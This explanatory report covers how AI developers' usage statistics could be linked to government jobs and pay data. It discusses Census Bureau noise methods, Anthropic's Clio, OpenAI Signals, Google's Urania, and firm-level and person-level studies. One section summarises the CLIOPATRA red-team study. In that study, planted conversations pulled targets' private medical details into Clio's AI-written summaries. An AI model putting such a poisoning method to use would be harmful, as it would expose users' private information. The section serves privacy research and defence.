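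The Bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and to finish changing the American Community Survey's methods by 2029. The White House budget office is reviewing other changes for 2030, including a citizenship question, Hardy told a Harvard panel in October (*Counted*, 2026). These were still proposals when Federal News Network published *Researchers and census advocates are raising concerns about proposed changes* on 10 November 2026. The noise ban is an administrative order rather than an act of Congress, so a later Commerce Secretary could withdraw it.

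Some states' agreements with the LEHD programme require the Bureau to add noise to the programme's wage-record statistics, and it will keep doing so until the agreements change. APDU considers the programme's long-term availability unclear.

### Permanent noise in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators

The Quarterly Workforce Indicators are LEHD's main published tables. They show jobs, hires, departures and pay by place, industry and type of worker. The Bureau protects them with noise, using a method older and simpler than differential privacy. It gives each employer a secret random factor, somewhat above or below 1 but never very close to it, and multiplies the employer's figures by it before adding them into any table. It also withholds some figures that rest on very few workers or firms.

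Suppose a brewery has 200 staff and a noise factor of 1.08. The tables count it as having 216. If it cuts its staff to 150 the next quarter, the tables count 162, and the published fall is still exactly 25 percent. Because the factor never changes, nobody can average the noise away by collecting many quarters. In a table covering hundreds of firms, the factors above and below 1 mostly cancel. This design suits studies of AI's effects, because economists usually care more about changes in employment than about its exact level.

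The method's weakness is that anyone who learns one true figure can work out all the others. If the brewery is alone in its cell and tells a newspaper that it has 200 staff, a reader can divide 216 by 200, find the factor and correct every past and future quarter. The method therefore depends on outsiders not knowing the true figures, which became a problem when the Bureau began linking wage records to lists that other organisations already held.

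### Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes

The closest precedent for linking AI usage to wages is Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes (PSEO), a programme that tracks university graduates' earnings. *A Roadmap to Better Data* (Huie and Troutman, 2019) describes how it began. In 2014 the University of Texas System wanted to know what its graduates earned, but it could see wage records only for those who stayed in Texas, and federal law bars a national database that follows students into work. The university system went to the Census Bureau, which already held wage records from nearly every state, and in 2017 the two began the pilot that became PSEO.

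Taking part is voluntary. A university system gets approval from its lawyers, agrees a statement of work with the Bureau and prepares a file on its graduates. The file contains each graduate's Social Security number, birth date, graduation year, degree and major, according to the Education Commission of the States' *Linking Postsecondary and Workforce Outcomes Data Nationally*. The Bureau replaces names and Social Security numbers with an anonymous identifier and uses it to find the same people in LEHD's jobs data. The Bureau then publishes tables of earnings one, five and ten years after graduation, by institution, degree and field of study.

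PSEO's earnings tables cover only people who worked in at least three of the year's four quarters and earned at least the equivalent of a full-time minimum wage. That makes the figures easier to compare, but it leaves out graduates who can't find steady work. In 2020, PSEO added separate counts of jobless and marginally employed graduates. A similar rule in a study of AI would remove many of the people the study was meant to find.

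The Bureau needed stronger protection than the workforce indicators had because many of its partner states had already matched their graduates to their own wage records. Those states knew the true earnings of all the graduates who had stayed in the state. Foote explains in *Differential Privacy in the Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes* that older methods would not have protected the data against such partners, and might also have exposed the methods that protected other statistics.

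The Census Bureau's *Technical Appendices for Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes* describes a way to publish typical pay without the heavy noise that totals and averages need. The Bureau sorts graduates into 21 pay bands and adds noise to the count in each band. The counts need less noise because any one person can change a count by only 1. The Bureau then calculates the median and quartiles from the noisy counts. Suppose these add up to 100, with 48 graduates earning less than $49,605 and 10 in the next band, which ends at $54,609. The median lies a fifth of the way into that band, so the Bureau would publish about $50,600. It chose the bands from a public survey rather than from the graduates' own pay, so the bands reveal nothing about that pay.

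The Census Bureau withholds a cell if its noisy count is below 30. A rule based on the true count would reveal whether the group had 29 members or 30. The Bureau's *Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes (PSEO)* data notices list other gaps unrelated to privacy. Carl Albert State College in Oklahoma lost some figures because Arkansas, where many of its graduates work, had supplied no wage data since 2018.

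A second set of tables shows which industries and regions graduates go to, with an epsilon of 1.5. At that level the noise leaves a count unchanged about 64 percent of the time and shifts it by one about 28 percent of the time. These small errors add up because most of the counts are zero. A course with 40 graduates can fill at most 40 of roughly 1,000 combinations of state and industry. If the Bureau only replaced negative counts with zero, the positive noise in the empty combinations would add more than 200 graduates who don't exist. So it also removes people one at a time until the total is right, choosing unlikely destinations more often. For a Colorado college, it is more likely to remove a graduate from Maine than one from Arizona.

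Correcting errors also uses privacy budget, as the Bureau found in 2021 when errors in the input data forced it to republish Louisiana's figures. When the government revised its list of fields of study, the Bureau avoided using more budget by converting the existing noisy counts to the new categories instead of returning to the original records. It used public data on degrees to estimate how to divide the counts among the new categories.

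PSEO has kept growing, even after the noise ban. The Census Bureau (2026) announced in August that the programme covered 1,117 institutions and about 40 percent of US college graduates.

### Which lessons apply to AI usage data

An AI developer could take the university's place in this arrangement, sending a list of users to an agency that holds wage records and getting back only protected tables. The matching would be harder, since developers don't collect Social Security numbers. The developer would resemble the states in PSEO because it would already know who its users were and perhaps where many of them worked, so the noise would have to protect users' wage records from the developer as well as from strangers.

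Relabelling would be a bigger problem for AI developers than it was for universities. The list of fields of study changes about once a decade, while a developer may replace the model that sorts conversations into tasks several times a year. Each time the developer recounted old conversations with a new model and published the results, it would use up more of the same users' privacy budget. PSEO's method of moving noisy counts between categories could help, provided the developer had a public sample showing how the old labels corresponded to the new ones.

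Replacing negative noisy counts with zero would inflate the figures for rare occupations. If a developer did this when publishing AI use for 900 occupations in every county, it would report users in thousands of cells that had none. The safest remedy is to release the unadjusted noisy counts alongside the adjusted ones, as the Census Bureau eventually did for the 2020 census, so that researchers can correct for the noise themselves.

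The census is a poor guide to how large a privacy budget to set. It happens once every ten years, whereas quarterly tables of AI use would come out 40 times in that period. If the quarterly budgets simply add up, splitting the census's budget of 17.14 equally would leave about 0.43 for each quarter. The census also doesn't need to hide whether someone took part, since the law requires everyone to respond. With AI data, people may want to hide from their employer that they have an account.

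Even perfectly accurate usage data would describe only one developer's customers. The Bureau can estimate how many people its census missed because it knows whom it was trying to count and runs a follow-up survey. No comparable check exists for AI use, so if the number of accountants using one chatbot in Anchorage fell by a fifth, an analyst could not tell whether they had stopped using AI or switched to a competitor. And if many people left an AI service after learning that their accounts would be linked to their pay, the linkage would change the behaviour researchers wanted to measure.

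## What usage data do AI developers release, and how are users protected?

Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish statistics on how people use their AI systems. Anthropic protects users mainly with rules, such as minimum group sizes and instructions telling an AI model to leave out private details. OpenAI sorts messages into fixed categories and adds noise under differential privacy. Neither company publishes anything as detailed as the number of people in Anchorage who used AI for accounting last quarter.

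### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations, and renamed it Anthropic Insights in 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. An AI model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Anthropic calls each question a facet. The model has instructions to leave out names and other private details.
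2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers. "Reconcile two ledgers" and "find out why the books don't balance" should end up together even though they share no important words.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again with instructions to omit private details.
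5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a broad heading such as writing help and work down to narrower ones.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94 percent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. In a separate audit of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries. The audit is good evidence about ordinary conversations, but it did not test deliberate attempts to make Clio reveal private information.

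Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, such as a differential privacy epsilon, because Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply one to free-text output. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it skips the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts.

### The Economic Index and outside studies

Anthropic used Clio to sort more than four million conversations by economic task for the first study in its Economic Index, according to *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google paper about an alternative to Clio. Later editions each drew on a seven-day sample until the June 2026 edition, for which Anthropic sampled some conversations every day. This let it report patterns by the hour.

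Continuous sampling makes the index much more useful for comparison with quarterly wage records. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax filing deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample that included that date would have greatly overstated AI use in tax work for the quarter.

The June edition labels conversations by task, by purpose (work, personal or coursework) and by which of more than 30 types of output Claude produced. It gives one set of monthly figures for Claude's chat service and Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, and another for the API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. The report doesn't state an epsilon.

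Anthropic matches each task to the occupation whose workers usually do it, which may not be the user's own. In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data, managers were 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks made up 4 percent of sessions.

Outside researchers have also begun to use Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The teams wrote their own questions, Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per team, and the teams received only summaries and percentages. The answers depended heavily on a question's wording, and errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

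If a model is asked what went wrong in each conversation, for example, it will report a fault even where there was none. It could similarly assign the user an occupation without evidence unless it were allowed to answer "unclear".

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of computing credit to try to identify users. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the researchers identified nobody but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially as a result.

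According to the appendix, readers can also sometimes work out a withheld figure by subtraction. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation. Subtraction could easily reveal such information in a table that included pay.

### An attack on Clio

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what a determined attacker could learn from Clio's summaries. They ran their own copy of Clio on public chatbot conversations and added invented medical conversations as targets. They then planted more conversations, designed to fall into the same group as a target and draw its details into the group's summary. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease.

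When the system ran on Claude models and contained about 1,000 conversations, the best version of the attack identified the correct disease for 39 of 100 targets, compared with 22 for guessing from the known facts alone. A more cautious version gave an answer only when a summary appeared to reveal the disease, and all 17 of its answers were correct.

The attack gets weaker as Clio processes more conversations, because the planted ones are less likely to share a group with the target. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version gave answers for 26 percent of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8 percent among 10,000 and 2 percent among 100,000. The 2 percent figure reflects only two targets, so it is a rough guide to the risk at full scale. The main tests left out Clio's final privacy check, but Annamalai and colleagues tested such checks separately and found that they missed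 major leaks.

Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical. It announces a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the dates or the research questions. Random sampling would also probably miss most of the planted conversations, because Claude handles so many others. Annamalai and colleagues reply that automated accounts already send AI services huge numbers of conversations, and that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance.

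Anthropic's argument about the risk of combining studies is probably right for one-off studies, but it is weaker for a series that samples every day, because an attacker would not need to guess the dates. Anthropic says it would reconsider this risk if it supported research that followed usage over time, which would include linking usage data to quarterly wage records.

### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI publishes no written summaries, which avoids leaks from them. Its Signals data consist of percentages and rankings for fixed categories. OpenAI (2026) launched Signals in February and promised quarterly updates. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

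According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the company prepared the first release from a random sample of 100,000 messages a month. The sample excluded deleted conversations and messages from users who had opted out of model training or given an age under 18. Software removed personal details and separated each message from its account. A small AI model then labelled each message, using up to ten earlier messages for context.

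The labels show whether a message is related to work, what its topic is, and whether the user is asking for information, asking ChatGPT to do something or just expressing a view. The model also assigns the message one of 332 O*NET "intermediate work activities", which are broader than tasks, such as "Reconcile financial data". OpenAI publishes each activity's share of US messages every month, combining rare activities. It also gives the mix of topics for US states and ranks the states by messages per person.

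The guarantee is a slightly looser form of differential privacy. It compares datasets that differ by one message instead of one person, and it adds a small allowance, δ (delta), for cases where the usual limit fails. According to its documentation, version 1.0 uses an epsilon of 2 and a delta of one divided by the number of messages that sampled users sent in the period. OpenAI has since released version 3.0, which may use other values.

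The privacy guarantee therefore applies to each message, not to each user or account. OpenAI's methodology page misleadingly describes the noise as hiding the presence of "any single individual (or small group)". For someone who sent 400 messages, the total privacy-loss limit could be far above 2. But the small sample reduces the practical risk. If OpenAI sampled one message in 10,000, someone who sent 1,000 messages a month would have about a one in ten chance of having any in that month's sample.

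To set the noise, OpenAI works out how much one message could change all the tables together. A message can appear in up to 21 sets of figures, once in each, with a weight of at most 1.5. The combined sensitivity is

$$\Delta=\sqrt{21\times 1.5^2}\approx 6.87.$$

OpenAI then reduces the noise because most messages are never sampled. If it drew its 100,000 messages from a billion, its formulas would typically give noise of about 3 messages per cell. Sampling error would be larger, since a cell with 100 sampled messages would typically vary by about 10 from one random sample to the next.

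The small sample limits the detail in Signals much more than the privacy noise does. Even if every sampled message came from the United States, only about 200 a month would come from Alaska, which has about 0.2 percent of the US population, and those would be spread across 332 work activities. With a much larger sample, OpenAI could publish far more local detail at the same epsilon per message.

### Google's Urania

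Liu and colleagues designed Urania to produce written summaries like Clio's with a formal privacy guarantee. Like Clio, it converts conversations into numbers and groups them, but it adds noise when choosing each group's centre and counting its members. It then drops groups whose noisy count is too small.

For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common words. Another model writes the summary from those words alone. If "Nome" isn't on the list, the summary can't reveal that a conversation mentioned it. The privacy guarantee holds whatever the other conversations contain, so an attacker can't defeat it by planting conversations.

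Urania's privacy protections cause a severe loss of detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on public chatbot conversations and checked how many topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The epsilon totals below include 1 for building the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total epsilon per conversation | Share of topics kept |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | No limit | 91% |
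| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

Even at the "high" setting, one conversation can multiply the probability of a result by up to about 148. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest.

AI graders nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries to the unprotected ones in 62 to 70 percent of comparisons. This preference is probably weak evidence of their usefulness. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the unprotected system filed the conversation under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". When the graders scored the systems separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

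Liu and colleagues also tried a simple attack that guessed whether a sensitive conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 means random guessing, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the unprotected system. With only 200 runs, chance could easily explain that gap. The mathematical proof is much better evidence of Urania's protection, but it covers one conversation at a time, and they leave protecting all of a user's conversations as an open problem.

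Google has since used Urania on real requests to create and edit images, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). *SHIP* (2026), by other researchers, proposes a newer method meant to improve on Urania. It notes that most earlier work protects each attribute separately. That is a problem for linkage, because separate tables of tasks and cities can't show how much accountancy work came from Anchorage.

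Clio's free-text summaries are better for discovering unexpected uses, which a fixed list can't include. But linking usage to wages requires the same categories every quarter, and O*NET already supplies them. So OpenAI's combination of fixed labels and noise is the better model for linkage, provided it protects each user rather than each message. It also avoids the grouping step that causes much of Urania's loss of detail.

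### What linkage would still need

The main public releases measure different things, so their figures can't simply be added together.

| Release | Products covered | What it counts | Type of figure | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index, June 2026 | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and direct API use | Mostly conversations | Mostly shares | None stated |
| OpenAI Signals | Personal ChatGPT plans | Messages | Shares and ranks | 2 per message in version 1.0 |
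| OpenAI Enterprise Signals | Business use of OpenAI products | Mostly active users and volume of text | Multiples, growth rates and ranks | None stated |

Usage percentages depend on whether a developer counts conversations or messages. Suppose an accountant has two conversations, one with 30 messages about a ledger and one with a single message about a holiday. Half of the conversations are about accountancy, but 97 percent of the messages are. OpenAI found that its own percentages changed when it switched from sampling conversations to sampling messages. Differences between the two companies' categories should be easier to fix, because O*NET groups its detailed tasks under broader activities, so Anthropic could publish its results under the same 332 headings as OpenAI.

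The definitions also need to stay the same over time. Signals went from version 1.0 to version 3.0 in eight months, and Anthropic expects the classification of Claude's work to "remain a moving target". If a new classifier labels more conversations as accountancy, accountancy use will appear to jump everywhere at once. Developers could reveal such breaks by labelling one month's data with both the old and new classifiers and publishing both sets of results.

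A topic's share of conversations can fall even as the number of conversations about it rises. If accountancy falls from 2 percent of conversations to 1 percent while total use triples, people are having 50 percent more conversations about accountancy. Rankings reveal even less, since every state could double its use without any change in rank. An economist comparing AI use with employment needs the number of users in each cell, or at least an index of how that number has changed. Developers have a commercial reason to withhold such figures because, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, competitors can learn about a company's customers from usage data.

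Business accounts are the largest gap in the released data for a study of work. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* covers them, but mostly gives figures without a baseline. For example, it reports that weekly users of Codex in legal roles grew 108-fold between February and June 2026, which could mean from 10 people to 1,080 or from 10,000 to more than a million. It describes the data as aggregated and de-identified but mentions no formal privacy guarantee.

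Employers may have better data on their own staff. According to *Adoption Telemetry*, by the consultant Young (2026), Microsoft's Copilot dashboard counts anyone who has deliberately used the assistant in the past 28 days as active, and lets companies export daily or weekly figures for individual users. A company could in principle join those figures to its payroll without involving Microsoft, but the result would cover only one firm and make it easy to monitor particular workers.

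Nobody outside the developers regularly checks the usage figures. The Imperial College team looked for privacy failures, and the researchers in Anthropic's pilot had to rely on the company to draw the sample and run the models. OpenAI compared its classifiers with human judgements, but used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on real Claude conversations, because people in the public collection were more likely to chat casually or write fiction. OpenAI's labels for work could have the same weakness, and outside economists cannot check.

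## At what level can AI use be joined to jobs and pay, and what has each level shown?

Analysts can link AI use to jobs and pay at three levels: shared categories such as occupation, individual firms, and individual people. Each level reveals more about particular users and employers than the one before. Comparisons of occupations have found little change in unemployment and possibly slower hiring of young people. Studies of firms disagree about whether companies that adopt AI grow or shrink. The best study of individuals found almost no effect on pay or hours through the end of 2024.

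### Joining by occupation, industry or place

Joining data by category requires only two tables that use the same categories, so outsiders can already compare AI use with employment by occupation using figures that developers publish.

Anthropic made such a join in 2026 using a measure it calls observed exposure, which estimates how much of an occupation's work people already do with Claude. A task counts if a language model, with extra software if necessary, could at least double the speed of the work and if the task appears often enough in work-related Claude use. It counts fully if Claude does it with little human input and half if Claude assists a person. The occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. If accountants spent 40 percent of their time on tasks that Claude automates, 20 percent on tasks where it assists and the rest on tasks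 that appear too rarely to count, their score would be 50 percent.

Computer programmers had the highest score, at 75 percent, while 30 percent of American workers, including cooks and bartenders, were in occupations that scored zero. Anthropic matched the scores to people in the Current Population Survey by occupation, then compared the most exposed quarter of workers with those in occupations that scored zero. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. If unemployment rose by 1 percentage point among the most exposed workers and by 0.8 points in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 0.2 points.

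Unemployment has risen slightly more among exposed workers since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but chance could easily explain the difference. The method can detect only gaps of about 1 percentage point or more. The exposed group is a quarter of the US labour force, or more than 40 million people, so AI could have put a few hundred thousand of them out of work without the method detecting it.

Anthropic found a possible effect on hiring. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations averaged 14 percent lower than in 2022, though this result is only just statistically significant. There was no such fall among workers over 25. The finding resembles earlier research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used records from the payroll company ADP and found a 6 to 16 percent fall in employment for the same age group in exposed occupations. But the young people who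 were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, found other work or gone back to college.

Under this method, every accountant gets the same score, including one who has never used AI. The score also depends on how people use Claude, though many of the surveyed workers may use a different assistant or none.

Analysts can get narrower categories by combining industry and state, such as finance in Ohio. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels did this in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*. They joined AI use from a Gallup survey of workers to employment and earnings from LEHD, the Census Bureau programme built on state wage records. Where AI use was higher, output grew faster after 2020. Employment also looked somewhat better, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. When the researchers replaced the Gallup data with Census Bureau figures that varied only by industry,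 the pattern in output did not appear.

The dates make it hard to credit AI with any of this growth. The surveys measured AI use in 2025 and early 2026, while the economic data covered 2016 to 2024. Industries that were already growing may have had more money to spend on AI. Makridis and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal.

### Why group figures can mislead

Suppose two occupations have 1,000 workers each. In the first, 60 percent of workers use AI and employment falls by 5 percent. In the second, 20 percent use AI and employment falls by 1 percent. These figures don't establish that using AI caused job losses, even though a straight line through the two points implies that employment fell by 9 percent among users and grew by 1 percent among non-users.

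However, the same totals fit very different stories about who lost work:

| Possible story | First occupation: 600 users | First occupation: 400 non-users | Second occupation: 200 users | Second occupation: 800 non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 54 jobs lost | 4 jobs gained | 18 jobs lost | 8 jobs gained |
| Only users lose jobs | 50 lost (8.3%) | None lost | 10 lost (5%) | None lost |
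| Only non-users lose jobs | None lost | 50 lost (12.5%) | None lost | 10 lost (1.25%) |

In every row, the first occupation loses 50 jobs and the second loses 10. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a pattern across groups also holds for the individuals in them. Data on 800 more occupations would not solve the problem unless the analyst could assume that users faced the same risk in every occupation.

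Group figures are more informative when nearly everyone or almost nobody in the group uses AI. If 980 of the 1,000 workers in the first occupation were users and nobody was hired, at least 30 of the 50 people who lost jobs must have been users, because only 20 workers were non-users.

Even if all the losses fell on non-users, AI could still have caused them. For example, accountants who used AI might have taken over the work of colleagues who didn't, and the firm might then have let those colleagues go. A person-by-person study could then make AI use seem to protect jobs, as with the call-centre worker who had no AI account. The occupation's total would show the loss but would not prove that AI caused it. Person-level data are therefore better for finding out who lost work, but comparing whole occupations may be better for measuring the total loss.

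Danish data show how occupation figures can mislead. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that employment of early-career workers had fallen in Denmark's exposed occupations, as it had in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut early-career jobs any more than workplaces that did not. An analyst with only the occupation figures would probably have blamed the decline on AI adoption.

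### Joining by firm

Two companies can employ the same mix of occupations and use very different amounts of AI. Linking the data by firm lets an analyst compare them, but it also puts each company's AI use and staffing in a single record that competitors would want to see.

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked AI spending to employment at 21,559 American firms. Data on what each firm paid AI vendors came from Ramp, a company that handles corporate card payments and bills. The employment data came from Revelio Labs, which compiles job histories from online professional profiles. The researchers matched firms across the two datasets by web domain.

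A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Of the 5,633 adopters, the top third by spending per employee were classed as high-intensity and the rest as low-intensity. High-intensity firms spent an average of about $34 per employee per month, compared with about $3 for low-intensity firms. Over the two years after adoption, high-intensity firms had 10.2 percent more staff on average than the comparison group, and 12 percent more entry-level staff. Low-intensity firms showed no clear change.

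The comparison group was firms that adopted AI later with similar intensity. These are a better comparison than firms that never adopted, because adopters were already growing faster and were more than three times as likely to have venture capital. But this comparison does not account for why a firm bought AI when it did. A start-up that has just raised money may subscribe to coding tools and hire ten people in the same month, and the study would associate the hiring with AI.

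Two results suggest that this happened. In three of the 11 months tested before adoption, employment at high-intensity firms already differed significantly from the comparison group, when chance alone would usually produce at most one such month. The estimated effect also rose to about 57 percent two years after adoption, though with wide uncertainty, which seems far too large for AI subscriptions alone to explain. The high-intensity firms were also small, averaging 27 employees, so a 10 percent gain was fewer than three people.

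Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio. Both companies benefit from showing that their data are useful, and Ramp handles the kind of spending that the study associates with growth. The three researchers describe their methods and many of the study's weaknesses, but outsiders would need access to both companies' records to repeat the work. The study misses free AI tools, subscriptions that employees buy for themselves and anything a firm pays for outside Ramp. Its employment figures depend on people keeping their online profiles up to date.

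Denmark's central bank found nearly the opposite using government records. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) joined an official survey of firms' technology use to a register of every wage payment in the country. They compared employment at firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with a projection of each firm's 2021–2022 trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11 percent further below trend than at similar firms that did not use AI.

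The whole gap came from firms with fewer than the equivalent of 100 full-time workers. They hired fewer people rather than laying more off, and the fall was steepest in AI-exposed occupations. Wages did not change. The study also shows the value of frequent government data. When Bonin and colleagues repeated the exercise with the same firms' annual accounts, the likely effect ranged from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 5 percent, too wide a range to be useful.

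The trend estimates are the study's main weakness. A firm that had 50 staff at the start of 2023 and had been growing by 10 percent a year would be expected to have about 67 by the end of 2025. If its growth slowed to 5 percent for reasons unrelated to AI, it would have 58, which is 13 percent below its trend. This would bias the result if Danish adopters had been growing faster than non-adopters before 2023, as American adopters had in Ramp's data. Bonin and colleagues report that both groups stayed close to their trends before 2023, but this is weak reassurance because they estimated the trends from those same years. They do not claim that AI caused the decline.

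Ramp's high-intensity adopters were also small, so firm size does not explain why the two studies disagree. Those adopters were mostly technology, finance and professional firms that chose to use Ramp, while the Danish survey covered a much broader range of firms. I trust the Danish data more on what happened to ordinary firms, because payroll records are better than online profiles. Both studies are weak evidence on whether AI caused the changes.

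The term "AI" also covers very different tools that firms adopt. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) linked two other Danish surveys to employment registers and found that adoption patterns depended heavily on the technology. A yes-or-no question about AI would group a warehouse's image-recognition system with a law firm's chatbot, even though the two could have opposite effects on hiring.

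### What the US Census Bureau has linked

The Census Bureau can link its own surveys to its own business records, so it doesn't need data from private companies. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) used the bureau's Annual Business Survey, which went to more than 850,000 firms and had a 69 percent response rate. The paper linked the answers to the Longitudinal Business Database, which tracks the employment and revenue of nearly every US firm, producing a sample of 447,000 firms.

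That study shows that a large government link is practical, but it provides no evidence about chatbots. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) explains that the survey's first questions were about 2017 and covered technologies such as voice recognition and automated guided vehicles.

The Bureau's newer survey relies on firms' own judgments of AI's effects. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32 percent of workers. The Bureau sampled about 1.2 million businesses, and about 117,000 responded.

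The survey asked how AI had affected each business's total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change. Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report a decrease if they used AI in more parts of the business or had invested more in it. After accounting for those factors, they found no clear link between reported decreases and how widely workers used AI in their own tasks.

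Answers like these could easily miss an effect on hiring. If a firm of 40 people hires nobody but would have hired two graduates had it not used AI, its manager may truthfully report no change. The decline in the Danish central bank's study came from reduced hiring of this kind. A survey can ask managers what they would have done without AI, but they may not know.

Estimates of how many firms use AI also depend on whom a survey asks and how. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, nearly four times the Census Bureau's figure. About nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment over the past three years.

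Workers may also use AI without their employer's involvement. Humlum and Vestergaard found that in Danish workplaces that neither encouraged nor provided chatbots, about 40 percent of workers in exposed occupations had used one at work. A firm-level study would count these workplaces as non-adopters, making adopters and non-adopters more alike and any real effect harder to detect.

### Joining by person

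By early December 2026, no published study appears to have linked an AI developer's logs to government wage records person by person. Separate projects have made parts of that link. OpenAI has linked its logs to job categories, Anthropic has linked its logs to survey answers, and researchers in Denmark have linked survey answers to wage records.

OpenAI matched ChatGPT users to employment categories for a 2025 study with the Harvard economist David Deming, which OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* announced. It used a data clean room, a controlled computing space where two parties' data are matched and only approved aggregates come out. A typical clean room works as follows:

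1. The developer sends the clean room a list of coded account identifiers, with labels for each account's conversations, such as "writing" or "data analysis".
2. Another organisation sends a list of people's occupations, with identifiers coded in the same way.
3. The clean room's software joins the rows whose codes agree. Neither organisation receives the joined file.
4. A researcher submits a question agreed in advance, such as what share of each occupation's messages concern writing.
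5. The software calculates the answer, removes any group below the minimum size and returns a table.

In OpenAI's study, an outside vendor held the data and researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned aggregates, according to a Harvard summary. Each group had to include at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Someone could still subtract one table from another to get figures for a smaller group, so whoever approves the queries has to consider them together. Users also have to trust the vendor, unless the matching uses cryptography that hides the records from it.

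The full study classified more than a million conversations, but its results by occupation could draw only on users with employment information. It covered consumer accounts, so it missed people who use ChatGPT only through an employer's account. It also had no information on what happened to people's jobs or pay afterwards.

Its main finding on occupations was that they looked similar. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that getting information, and making decisions and solving problems, were among the five most common work activities in nearly every occupation. Deming told Harvard's news service (2025) that educators most commonly used it for documenting or recording information, rather than teaching. This similarity is a problem for studies that join data by occupation, because a message about recording information could have come from someone in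 almost any job.

A later OpenAI study, *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), measured the problem directly. It analysed more than 800,000 work-related messages from Americans who had a personal ChatGPT account and had also stated their role in a ChatGPT Business account. OpenAI linked the stated role to the messages in the personal account. A model then assigned each message to an O*NET work activity, and the researchers checked whether that activity belonged to the sender's occupation.

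About 61.5 percent of messages, such as requests for help with an email, were too generic to belong to any one occupation. Another 21.8 percent fitted the sender's own occupation, and 16.8 percent fitted someone else's. Of the occupation-specific messages, then, 43.5 percent concerned another occupation's work. Among designers the figure was 75 percent, so a study that inferred occupations from conversations could assign about three-quarters of designers' occupation-specific messages to the wrong occupation.

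Part of this mismatch may come from gaps in O*NET. If designers have been writing marketing copy for years but O*NET doesn't list it among their tasks, the study will count it as another occupation's task. The result also depends on how similar two activities must be for the researchers to treat them as the same. But even half the measured rate would make comparisons between occupations much less clear.

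The sample covered eight broad job groups, including finance, engineering and sales. It left out people who hadn't stated a role or had no personal account. Chin and Richmond warn against applying the figures to ChatGPT Enterprise, and they did not try to estimate effects on employment. The study could show which tasks people used ChatGPT for, but not whether they had done those tasks before or whether a colleague lost work as a result.

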